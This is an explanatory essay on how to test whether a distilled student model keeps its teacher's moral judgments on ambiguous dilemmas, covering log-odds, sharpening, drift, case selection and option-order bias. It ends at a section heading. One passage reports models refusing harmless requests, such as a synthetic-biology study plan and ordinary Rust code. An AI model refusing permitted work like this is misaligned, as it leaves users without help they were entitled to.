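# How to measure whether a student model keeps its teacher's value judgments on edge cases

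## What is being measured: copying, sharpening and drift

Distillation is the training of one language model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make a small, cheap model do what a large, expensive one does. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, trace the method to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean and follow its spread from image labels to instruction-following, style and multi-step reasoning. A student may also pick up how its teacher judges hard questions of value, such as whether a kind lie is acceptable or when loyalty to a friend outweighs fairness to a stranger. Or it may judge them more firmly than the teacher did, or differently. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work has mostly looked at whether students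 keep their teachers' general capabilities, and that matching a teacher's predictions does not guarantee a match in everything else. Value judgments therefore need to be measured separately, which requires defining what counts as a match.

### Three ways to train a student

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. A student can therefore learn from the text the teacher wrote, or from the probabilities it assigned at each step.

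The simplest form of distillation uses only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the student trains to predict those answers token by token. Anyone who can query the teacher can do this without access to its internals. The student can pick up a disposition even if the prompts have nothing to do with values. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that students picked up a teacher's preference for owls from strings of numbers, provided both models started from the same base model.

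A richer form gives the student the teacher's full distribution at every position. Fang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an image classifier. A student trained only on a photograph's label learns that it shows a cat. If the teacher assigns 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit, a student trained on those probabilities also learns that this cat looks rather like a fox. The same applies to verdicts. If the teacher's next token is "acceptable" with probability 0.60, a student trained on that probability learns how close the call was, which it couldn't learn from a single sampled answer of "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

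In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token at that point. *On-Policy Distillation*, an introduction to the technique by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a chess analogy to explain the motive. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is more like playing your own games while a coach grades every move.

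### Edge cases

An edge case is a question that a value or rule does not settle, so careful judges disagree about it, or one model gives different answers when asked repeatedly. Suppose a friend has spent a month knitting you a sweater that you find ugly, and she asks whether you like it. Saying yes would be kind but dishonest, and sensible people disagree about whether it is acceptable. Lying to the same friend to get at her savings is not an edge case, because it is both unkind and dishonest.

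*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 models on 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Most models chose the commonsense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones, though some had a definite preference in those too.

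Those exceptions matter because a case can meet only half of the definition, dividing people while the teacher gives nearly the same verdict every time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that models typically choose one option with little indecision on moral dilemmas where people waver. Such a case is still an edge case, but if the teacher already gives one verdict 98 times in 100, a student can give it only slightly more often.

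### How benchmark scores can stay level

Similar benchmark scores, the usual evidence that a student resembles its teacher, are weak evidence about edge cases. The most obvious reason is that most benchmarks test something else. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained several versions of Qwen3-32B to be more or less willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed between 0.740 and 0.745 across the versions, while the share of scenarios in which the model avoided the harmful option ranged from 0.25 to 0.56.

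Averages also hide changes that cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right while overall accuracy barely moves. It studies compressed models, such as those with weights stored at lower precision. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) counts flips across 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. Compression changes a model much less than training a new one does, so there is little reason to expect distilled students to match their teachers more closely.

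A benchmark made of ethical questions can have the same problem. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) ran a preliminary battery on models before and after fine-tuning. It covered seven dimensions of alignment, including self-interest and acceptance of human oversight. Those two dimensions shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. Kaplan then wrote new questions, each of which had to have an aligned answer that no reasonable reviewer would dispute. That rule is sensible for a safety test, but it excludes edge cases, so a model could get the same score after reversing its judgment on a case like the sweater.

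### A judgment is a probability

A model can answer the same question differently each time because it samples its tokens at random. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put moral questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, ten times per condition. The most common answer had a median share of between 63% and 84%, depending on the question. The answers were points on a five- or seven-point scale, which allows more variation than a yes or no. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts days or weeks apart and got the same answer 98.8% of the time from the most consistent of three models and 85.6% of the time from the least consistent.

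In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models for repeated verdicts on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases, concentrated among the morally ambiguous ones. Because edge cases are all morally ambiguous, self-disagreement should be higher on them than on ordinary dilemmas.

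The teacher and student should therefore be compared on judgment probability, the share of times a model gives a particular verdict when asked about the same case repeatedly. Scherrer and colleagues formally define this as action likelihood, the total probability of all possible replies that express a given choice, whatever the wording. There are too many possible replies to add up, so they sample some, sort them by the choice each expresses, and count. If 60 of 100 replies call the white lie acceptable, the estimate is 0.60. The verdict a model gives most often is its modal verdict, here "acceptable".

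Single verdicts are noisy. On a case where the teacher's judgment probability is 0.60, a perfect copy asked once will contradict the teacher asked once 48% of the time. Using the modal verdict removes most of this noise but still doesn't show how far the probability has moved. A shift from 0.60 to 0.95 leaves the modal verdict unchanged, even though it is much larger than a shift from 0.52 to 0.48, which reverses it.

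*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) shows the second effect in a distilled model, on 1,273 medical questions with 64 sampled answers to each. Distillation raised the average share of correct answers from 71.4% to 76.2%. The majority answer went from wrong to right on 159 questions and from right to wrong on 40. In most of the corrections, the right answer had already been the runner-up before distillation. The student rarely found new answers. Its probabilities shifted somewhat, which changed the majority answer where the top answers were close, as they are almost by definition in edge cases.

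### Log-odds, and five dilemmas

Probabilities are awkward to compare directly, because a step of ten points means different things in different places. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 is a mild change of leaning. Going from 0.89 to 0.99 cuts the exceptions from eleven in a hundred to one. Log-odds correct for this. The odds of a verdict are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

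$$\text{log-odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judgment probability of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 and log-odds of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. An even split has log-odds of 0. Log-odds are positive when the judgment leans towards "acceptable" and negative by the same amount when it leans equally far the other way, so a probability of 0.40 gives about −0.41. Raising *e* to the log-odds gives the odds, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability.

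Five invented dilemmas each set kindness against honesty, as the sweater example does. In every one, "acceptable" means that the kind untruth is acceptable. The table gives the probability of that verdict for a teacher and three students.

| Dilemma | Teacher | Teacher's log-odds | Student A | Student B | Student C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
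| 3 | 0.40 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.30 | −0.85 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Student A is a faithful copy because its judgment probabilities match the teacher's on each case, within measurement error. A student that called the first dilemma acceptable every time would agree with the teacher's most common verdict, but it would not be a faithful copy because it would not reproduce the teacher's doubt.

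Student B shows sharpening. It leans the same way as the teacher on each case, but more strongly. Its log-odds are the teacher's multiplied by 3, which is the same as cubing the odds. On the first dilemma 1.5 cubed is 3.375, and 3.375/4.375 gives 0.77. The multiplication pushes every case away from an even split, upwards if the teacher leaned towards "acceptable" and downwards if it leaned against, so no modal verdict changes. It resembles turning down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its draws are. When the verdict is a single token, cutting the temperature to a third multiplies the log-odds between two verdicts by exactly 3. (A multiplier below 1 would describe a student more hesitant than its teacher, which can also happen.)

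Student C has drifted, meaning that its leaning itself differs from the teacher's. Its log-odds are the teacher's minus 1.05 on every dilemma. On the first, 0.405 − 1.05 = −0.645, which converts back to a probability of 0.34. The five changes range from 17 percentage points on the last dilemma to 26 on the first, but they are equal in log-odds. Drift that moves many cases the same way, here towards honesty over kindness, is called a directional shift. This label depends on how the cases are coded. If "acceptable" favoured kindness in some dilemmas and honesty in others, the same fall in "acceptable" verdicts would not show a shift towards either value.

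Drift can also be scatter, where the changes differ from case to case and have no common direction. A student that put the first dilemma at 0.80 and the second at 0.46 would have moved up by about one unit of log-odds on the first and down by about one unit on the second. Over many cases like these, the average change could be close to zero even though the student's advice on individual dilemmas would differ from the teacher's. Real students can sharpen, shift and scatter at once.

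Student C is stricter about kind lies than its teacher. We can measure how much its judgments changed and in which direction, but not whether the change is an improvement. A change in score on an arithmetic benchmark is a gain or a loss because the benchmark has an answer key, which edge cases lack. A developer who thought the teacher too quick to excuse lies would welcome student C's strictness, while one who thought the teacher had it about right would want to undo it.

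### Why training might sharpen or scatter

The distillation method gives some reason to expect one outcome over another. Training on the teacher's full probabilities usually minimises the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that penalises the student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse divergence, which penalises the student for giving probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a teacher distribution that has two equal peaks and a student that can form only one. The student spreads across both peaks when it minimises the forward divergence, but concentrates on one of them when it minimises the reverse.

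If a teacher is split 60/40 between two answers and the student settles on one of them, the student has sharpened the teacher's judgment. Both divergences are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly, so neither gives a better score to a sharpened student than to an exact copy. The two divergences favor different students when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, because it is too small or has trained too little.

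Experiments give mixed evidence of sharpening. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, compared a teacher with its on-policy student on competition mathematics. The teacher's probabilities were widely spread at 18.5% of tokens and the student's at 6.8%, which is consistent with sharpening. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that the student's entropy, a standard measure of spread, rose at positions where student and teacher agreed on the most likely token before training. It went from 0.112 to 0.251 in a Llama model and from 0.097 to 0.230 in a Gemma model. This compares each student with its own earlier state, so the students may still have been more certain than their teachers.

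Cui and Pei (2026, *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*) trained ten small students on single sampled answers from GPT-2 to biomedical questions and found that the students' answers were noticeably less varied than the teacher's. They attributed this to each student seeing only one sampled answer per question. But in another experiment, twenty students that shared the same training answers and starting weights gave answers about as varied as the teacher's, in fact very slightly more so.

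Cui and Pei also changed the students' starting weights slightly before training, while keeping the teacher's answers fixed. The students then matched the teacher less closely and differed more from one another. If value judgments behave the same way, some of the scatter in any one student comes from chance in its training, and a second student of the same teacher would scatter differently. None of these experiments tested value judgments, so they can suggest what a given student may have done but can't replace testing it directly.

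## Building the set of edge cases

The five dilemmas above came with their probabilities filled in, but a real test starts from a pool of candidate questions, most of which will be too easy. The tester has to collect or generate candidates, find the ambiguous ones, remove near-duplicates, add some clear cases as anchors, and withhold part of the set from anyone who trains the student.

### Collecting candidates

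*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, draws on the usual sources: everyday dilemmas from one published collection, dilemmas facing an AI agent from another, and scenarios based on the ethics literature and on debate cases. Published dilemmas are free, and earlier results exist for many of them, but the teacher and the student may both have been trained on them. Having a language model write new dilemmas avoids that problem, but the whole set then reflects that model's habits of style and topic.

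Most dilemmas offer only two options, which can produce disagreement that has little to do with values. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 307 two-option dilemmas two more options, a compromise and a reframing that changes the terms of the conflict. Human participants chose one of the additions a little over 60% of the time. In the sweater example, many people would neither lie nor call the sweater ugly, but would say how touched they were by the month of work. A near-even split between the two original answers could hide a majority that wants neither. The case writer can include this third answer as an option or rule it out by having the friend insist on a yes or a no.

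Who writes the answer options also matters. The 15 language models in the same study chose an added option 41% of the time when people had written it and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had, while people's choices barely changed. The two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. Still, it seems unwise to let the teacher write the options for its own test.

### Division among people

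One way to find ambiguous cases is to check whether people disagree about them. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each one as a neutral retelling, partly so that models would not recognise the source. They then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling still looked like a forum post, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 each.

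Each dilemma has a consensus score, which runs from 0.5, where commenters split evenly, to 1.0, where they all agree. The dataset groups the dilemmas by score into five bands of 323 or 324 each. The band from 0.5 to 0.6 can supply the edge cases, although all the commenters come from one English-speaking online community.

Thirty-two judgments give only a rough score, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way on an evenly divided question. Many datasets have far fewer judges. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them chose the same action 65% to 69% of the time. That shows the dilemmas were hard as a group, but three judgments per dilemma are too few to show which ones were hard. If 80% of the public favours one option, three people drawn at random will still split two to one 48% of the time. If the public is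 evenly divided, they will be unanimous 25% of the time. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) uses a much more heavily judged collection, with 17,290 human responses to 56 dilemmas, or about 309 each. About thirty judges per case is probably a sensible compromise for sorting cases into broad bands.

An earlier dataset, MoralChoice, also separates clear cases from ambiguous ones. Scherrer and colleagues built it for a 2023 survey and based it on ten rules of common morality, such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". For the low-ambiguity half, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios, each with one good action and one that broke a rule. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, then kept the 687 in which a majority of three annotators judged one action clearly preferable. For the high-ambiguity half, they wrote 100 scenarios by hand in which both actions were unattractive, had an older OpenAI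 model generate 2,000 from those examples, and cut the result to 680. These scenarios were designed to be ambiguous, but annotators did not vote on whether they were, so there is no count of how people divide on each one.

Such labels can also become outdated as a guide to how models respond. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on 302 of the high-ambiguity scenarios, some slightly reworded. For 19 of the models, the median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5, and for newer releases often below 0.25. In 2023, most models had been close to an even split.

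Models' answers also don't always vary where people disagree. Russo and colleagues asked each model about each dilemma as many times as there were human judgments. The models' answers came close to the human split where people agreed. On the most contested dilemmas, GPT-based models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, often because they kept giving the same verdict. *Who Gets the Kidney?* found similar consistency even when models were given an explicit way to express indecision. Questions that divide people are therefore worth asking, but the teacher may give the same verdict every time on many of them.

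### The teacher's own uncertainty

The alternative is to ask the teacher each question repeatedly and keep those on which its verdict varies. This guarantees that the probability of a given verdict can either rise or fall, which selecting questions on which people disagree does not. It also takes little compute, and the repeated answers give a first estimate of the probabilities that the test will compare.

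Some teachers hardly vary, however. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled four models 15 times on each of 200 dilemmas and computed a normalised entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly over all five available verdicts. The average was 0.157 for DeepSeek V3 but only 0.043 for GPT-4.1. Yet on the full set of dilemmas, any two of the four models disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, selecting on its own uncertainty would leave out many dilemmas on which another model came down firmly on the other side. (They sampled at a temperature of 0.4. At a temperature of 1 the method would find somewhat more.)

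A set containing only cases that the teacher found hard would miss drift on cases the teacher found easy. For example, it would miss a change as large as a student answering "acceptable" half the time where the teacher gave that answer 95% of the time.

Small samples also hide uncertainty in a model's verdicts. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured consistency with six queries per scenario and found models generally consistent. But a model that gives one verdict 90% of the time will give it in all six queries 53% of the time. Sauter and Schirmer used 60 samples per scenario. They also report "boundary mass", the share of scenarios on which a model's probability of giving a verdict lies within a chosen distance of 0.5. Computing the teacher's boundary mass on a published set before building anything is a quick way to find out whether the set has enough edge cases for that teacher.

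A teacher's answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to values, such as the order of the options or a failure to understand the question. Repeating the question is not enough to distinguish these causes from moral uncertainty.

### Disagreement among models

Researchers can use a panel of models to find questions that each model answers confidently but on which the models disagree. The largest example is *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025). The paper searches for requests on which model specs, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave, give conflicting or unclear guidance.

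The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that earlier research had found in Claude's conversations with users, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs and had a language model write, for each pair, a user request that no answer could satisfy without trading one value against the other. They then had each request rewritten twice, once to strongly favour each value. In one request, the user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers split the writing among three models because each had its own style and favourite topics. After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, they had over 410,000 scenarios.

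Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Asking a language model directly for a score had given unreliable results, so the researchers scored the answers in two stages. Claude 4 Opus first wrote a rubric for each value, describing seven possible answers from one that strongly opposed the value (0) to one that strongly favoured it (6). A model then matched each of the twelve real answers to the closest description. The disagreement score for a scenario *x* and a group of models *M* is

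$$D(x,M)=\max_{v\in\{v_1,v_2\}}\mathrm{STD}\left(\{r_i^{v}\}_{i\in M}\right)$$

where $r_i^{v}$ is the score of model *i*'s answer on value *v*, and STD is the standard deviation. In words, it is the spread of the models' scores on whichever of the two values divides them more.

Zhang and colleagues kept scenarios with a score of at least 1.5. The score is a standard deviation, which can be at most half the range, so at least two models must be three or more points apart, for example one neutral and one at an extreme. Six models at 1 and six at 4 give a score of 1.5. The threshold is hard to reach when only one model differs from the rest. Eleven models at 1 and one at 6 give only 1.38. A tester whose teacher is one of the twelve models would therefore miss most cases where the teacher differs from all the others.

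There is evidence that high scores pick out questions that the rules leave unsettled. The researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published spec. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and on 5.1% of those with high disagreement among OpenAI models, and the researchers traced such failures to contradictions or ambiguities in the spec. The checks were uncertain, however. Three models did the checking, and any two of them agreed 68% to 77% of the time across 5,000 answers. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several judges on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.42. This figure measures agreement on the checks against the spec, not the reliability of the 0–6 scores that selected the scenarios.

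Models can also disagree about easy questions. Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a study plan in synthetic biology because of a safety filter, and several larger models refused to write ordinary Rust code because it used a feature called "unsafe". Such cases measure filters more than values, so a person should read the selected cases and remove any like these.

The method fails where models share a leaning. In one MoralChoice scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. People disagree sharply about assisted suicide, but GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 all strongly preferred to refuse. With these models as the panel, the method would discard the question as easy. Across the high-ambiguity scenarios, the correlation between any two of the four models was at least 0.75.

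### Filling the set

It makes sense to record all three measures for every candidate, where the budget allows, and then choose cases so that the teacher's judgment probabilities cover a wide range. Cases where the teacher is evenly split are less useful because their log-odds are zero, so sharpening doesn't change them. The probability changes most when the teacher leans moderately to one side. If the log-odds triple, as they did for student B, 0.70 becomes 0.93 and 0.90 becomes 0.999.

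The set should also include both cases where the teacher leans towards "acceptable" and cases where it leans towards "unacceptable". If the teacher leans towards "acceptable" on every case, a student that says "acceptable" more often could have exaggerated the teacher's leanings or become more lenient in general, and evaluators can't tell which. A smaller group of cases on which people or models disagree but the teacher is firm will show whether the student reverses the teacher's firm verdicts.

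The next step is to remove near-duplicates. Ten versions of the sweater dilemma would count one judgment ten times and make the result look more certain than it is. Zhang and colleagues turned every scenario into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Their program multiplied each scenario's disagreement score by its distance from the scenarios already picked, repeatedly picked the one with the highest product, and stopped when that product fell below 0.8. This method keeps the more divisive of two similar scenarios, and it keeps unusual scenarios because they are far from all the others. It left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement across all twelve models.

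The right minimum distance between scenarios depends on the purpose. In a separate analysis without the disagreement weights, the researchers treated scenarios as distinct at a distance of 0.4. In one pair at that distance, both scenarios involve a parent deciding whether to take a startup job with 70- to 80-hour weeks while the children are small. A teacher's verdicts on those two would probably be correlated. In the example pair at 0.6, a manager reports a bad quarter to the team, and a chief executive wonders whether to tell staff that the company is running out of cash. A distance of 0.6 looks safer for measuring drift.

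### Clear cases as anchors

Anchors are cases with an answer that hardly anyone disputes, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian. They show whether the student can still understand a moral question and answer in the required format. If it fails them, changes in its answers on the edge cases may reflect confusion rather than different values.

Student models are often small, and Scherrer and colleagues found that the smallest models in their survey were uncertain even in low-ambiguity scenarios. OpenAI's small models changed their answers with the order of the options or the form of the question, while those from Google and the BigScience project were uncertain however the researchers asked. Such a student would also seem uncertain on edge cases, and without anchors a tester might mistake this for a softening of the teacher's judgments.

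Anchors can come from the low-ambiguity half of MoralChoice and from the top band of the Moral Dilemma Dataset (consensus above 0.9), whose dilemmas read more like questions people really ask. Cases from both sources need checking, because a case can serve as an anchor only if the teacher gives the expected answer. In some low-ambiguity scenarios, such as faking a foul in basketball or dealing oneself better cards, at least seven of the 28 models in the original survey strongly preferred the action that the annotators had rejected. It also helps to include both anchors where the expected answer is "acceptable" and anchors where it is "unacceptable", since a student that always said "acceptable" would pass a set containing only the first kind.

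Anchors should be scored separately from edge cases. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) computes a single rate of matching answers between two models over 1,367 clear and ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. That is a reasonable measure of general similarity, but it can hide disagreement on the ambiguous scenarios. Two models that agreed on 98% of the clear scenarios and only 60% of the ambiguous ones would score 79%.

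### Selecting on one sample and measuring on another

Choosing cases by how a model answered lets in some that looked evenly split only by chance. Suppose a tester asks the teacher about 1,000 candidates, ten times each, and keeps those with four to six "acceptable" verdicts. Suppose the teacher's true split is 50/50 on 200 candidates and 80/20, either way, on the other 800. A 50/50 case passes the filter 66% of the time and an 80/20 case only 12% of the time, but because there are four times as many 80/20 cases, they make up about 42% of the kept set on average.

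| True split | Candidates | Cases kept | Share of favoured verdict in the selecting sample | Share when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 200 | 131 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80/20 | 800 | 96 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

More than 40% of the supposedly balanced cases are actually lopsided. (On the 50/50 cases neither verdict is favoured, so the table gives the share of "acceptable" verdicts.) On the 96 lopsided cases, the teacher's recorded share for the favoured verdict is 0.57 because the filter let through only unusual samples. A student that copies the teacher perfectly will give that verdict 80% of the time. Its leaning will seem about five times as strong as the teacher's in log-odds (1.39 versus 0.28), even though the two are the same.

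Asking the teacher about each case more times reduces this error. With 60 askings per case and the same band of 40% to 60%, fewer than one of the 800 lopsided cases would be likely to get through. Some error remains because a real pool also contains cases at 60/40 and 65/35. Choosing anchors by the teacher's answers creates the opposite error. If a tester picks cases that the teacher answered the same way ten times out of ten, some will be cases it would normally answer differently one time in ten, and a perfect copy will look less firm than its teacher. Human consensus is a better basis for choosing anchors.

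Selecting cases because the teacher and student disagreed inflates the disagreement rate if the tester reuses the original answers. Suppose each model has a 0.60 probability of answering yes to each of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. Asked once each, they will disagree on about 480 cases, or 48%, which is the rate expected even if the student is a perfect copy. If the tester keeps only those 480 cases and reports the original answers, the disagreement rate is 100%. If the tester asks both models again, they will disagree on about 230 of the 480, or 48%.

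The remedy is to select cases on one sample and measure on another. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this when they tested whether a model's uncertainty predicts how easily its verdict flips. They computed uncertainty from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) uses past runs of coding agents to choose test problems and judges the choice only on later runs. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address the same problem for prompts, since the prompt that scores best on a sample usually does worse on new questions. They repeatedly split the questions into one part for choosing and one for scoring, then average the results. With 30 teacher answers per case, a tester could select on 15 and measure on the other 15, then swap the halves and average.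 If the tester selected cases using only the teacher's answers, the student's answers are already independent of the selection.

Fresh answers remove the part of the exaggeration that comes from chance, but they don't make a biased set representative. If the student has really changed on 50 cases out of 1,000, and the tester keeps the cases on which it seemed to have changed, those 50 will be heavily over-represented however often the tester asks again. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) has a milder version of this problem. It built its test set from the questions that were hardest for two small models, neither of which had trained on the questions it scored. The set is still harder for models like those two than a random draw would be. To estimate how much a student has drifted, the tester needs cases chosen without looking at the student's answers.

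### Cases the student has seen

Part of the set should stay hidden from the people who write the distillation prompts or choose between versions of the student. If they can see the cases, they can add them to the training data or pick the version that does best on them, and the student will look more faithful to its teacher than it is on other cases. *MOREBENCH* makes 500 of its scenarios public and reserves the rest as a private test.

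Even without any such tuning, the distillation data may cover some edge cases and not others. The student could learn from the teacher's answers on the covered cases, but it has to extend what it learned elsewhere to the rest. Russo and colleagues offer a loose comparison from prompting. They steered models with profiles of the values that people cite on each topic, which cut the average gap between models and people from 22 percentage points to 8 on the original dilemmas. Most of the benefit carried over to 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

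Covered cases can also mislead. If the student memorised one sampled answer per prompt, then on cases where the teacher is split 60/40, it would be certain of the teacher's favoured verdict about 60% of the time and equally certain of the opposite verdict the rest of the time. It would seem more certain than the teacher and prone to reversing its verdicts, though it might match the teacher well on questions it had never seen. The teacher may still influence uncovered cases, as it did when students picked up a liking for owls from number strings, so results for covered and uncovered cases need to be reported separately.

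A developer who controls the training can compare edge cases that were in the distillation prompts with ones that weren't by adding a randomly chosen half to the prompts and keeping the other half private. Any systematic difference between the halves then comes from coverage. If the distillation data is public, an outsider with only the finished student can use the embeddings that found near-duplicates to find the training prompt closest to each case. If it isn't, the outsider can write new cases after the student's release. The training data can't have contained those cases, but it may have contained similar ones.

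## Asking both models in the same way

Giving the teacher and student the same prompts under the same settings isn't quite enough for a fair comparison, because two models can hold the same judgments and still respond differently to the same prompt. One may tend to pick whichever option comes first, hedge more, or change its answer after a few sentences of reasoning. A student that kept its teacher's judgments but acquired a new habit like these would appear to have drifted.

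### A student that prefers option A

Suppose a tester gives both models the five dilemmas about kind lies, always with "acceptable" as option A and "unacceptable" as option B. The teacher has no preference between the letters. The student has exactly the teacher's judgments, plus a bias towards option A that adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever verdict is listed there.

| Dilemma | Teacher | Student, "acceptable" as A | Student, "acceptable" as B | Student, averaging the two log-odds |
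|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

A tester who used only the first order would find that the student accepts the lie 72% of the time on average, against 51% for the teacher, and that it reverses the teacher's usual verdict on dilemmas 3 and 5. That looks like a shift from honesty towards kindness. Swapping the options reverses the pull, and averaging the two log-odds removes it. (Averaging the two probabilities nearly works, but it gives 0.58 on the first dilemma and 0.34 on the last, which a tester could mistake for a slight softening.)

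Option order can affect real models this much. *ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models play android characters from a video game and used every order of the options equally often. In one scene, OpenAI's o3-mini took a violent man's gun 64.4% of the time when that option came first and 39.0% when it came second. The benchmark also gives each model a stability score, where 1 means that order has no effect. All 12 models scored above 0.9, but so did a program that chose at random, so a high score is less reassuring than it seems.

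Training can change how much the order of the options affects a model's verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Gemma model to write better moral arguments. Reversing the options flipped its verdict on 14.3% of the high-ambiguity MoralChoice scenarios before training and on 6.6% afterwards. A tester therefore can't assume that a student has its teacher's order bias, even if both started from the same weights.

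The direction of the bias can also depend on the question format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer openly, but towards the last-listed option by 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions. A correction estimated in one format may therefore increase the bias in another.

The order of the options can change individual answers even when it barely changes the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) asked the same questions with the options, including "unknown", in three orders. Using a single order misstated the overall share of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 points, but 7.8% of the questions switched between an answer and "unknown" because of position alone. A case-by-case comparison of judgments would pick up all of those switches.

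### Yes-or-no questions

Swapping the order of the options is not enough for a yes-or-no question, because a "yes" combines an affirmative verdict, the word "yes" and a position among the options. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* varied these separately for ten models on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials, and measured each bias on a scale with a maximum of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased in the yes-or-no format, but when neutral labels replaced the words, it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the question, whether it was asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it.

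To cancel such a pull, the tester can ask both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", each with the options in both orders, and count a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second as the same verdict. The study models the answers to such a pair of questions as

$$\text{log-odds}(p_{\pm})=\frac{\theta\pm m}{s}$$

where θ is the model's leaning on the case, *m* is the pull of the question's form, and *s* is small for a decisive model and large for a hesitant one. The pull has opposite signs in the two versions, so it drops out of the average.

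This formula also explains why order bias affects edge cases most. A pull of 1 in log-odds, like the student's in the table, opens a gap of about 45 points between the two orders when the judgment probability is 0.60, but only about 2 points when it is 0.99. The same bias can therefore seem negligible on an ordinary ethics benchmark and have a large effect on a set of edge cases.

### Wording, context and system prompts

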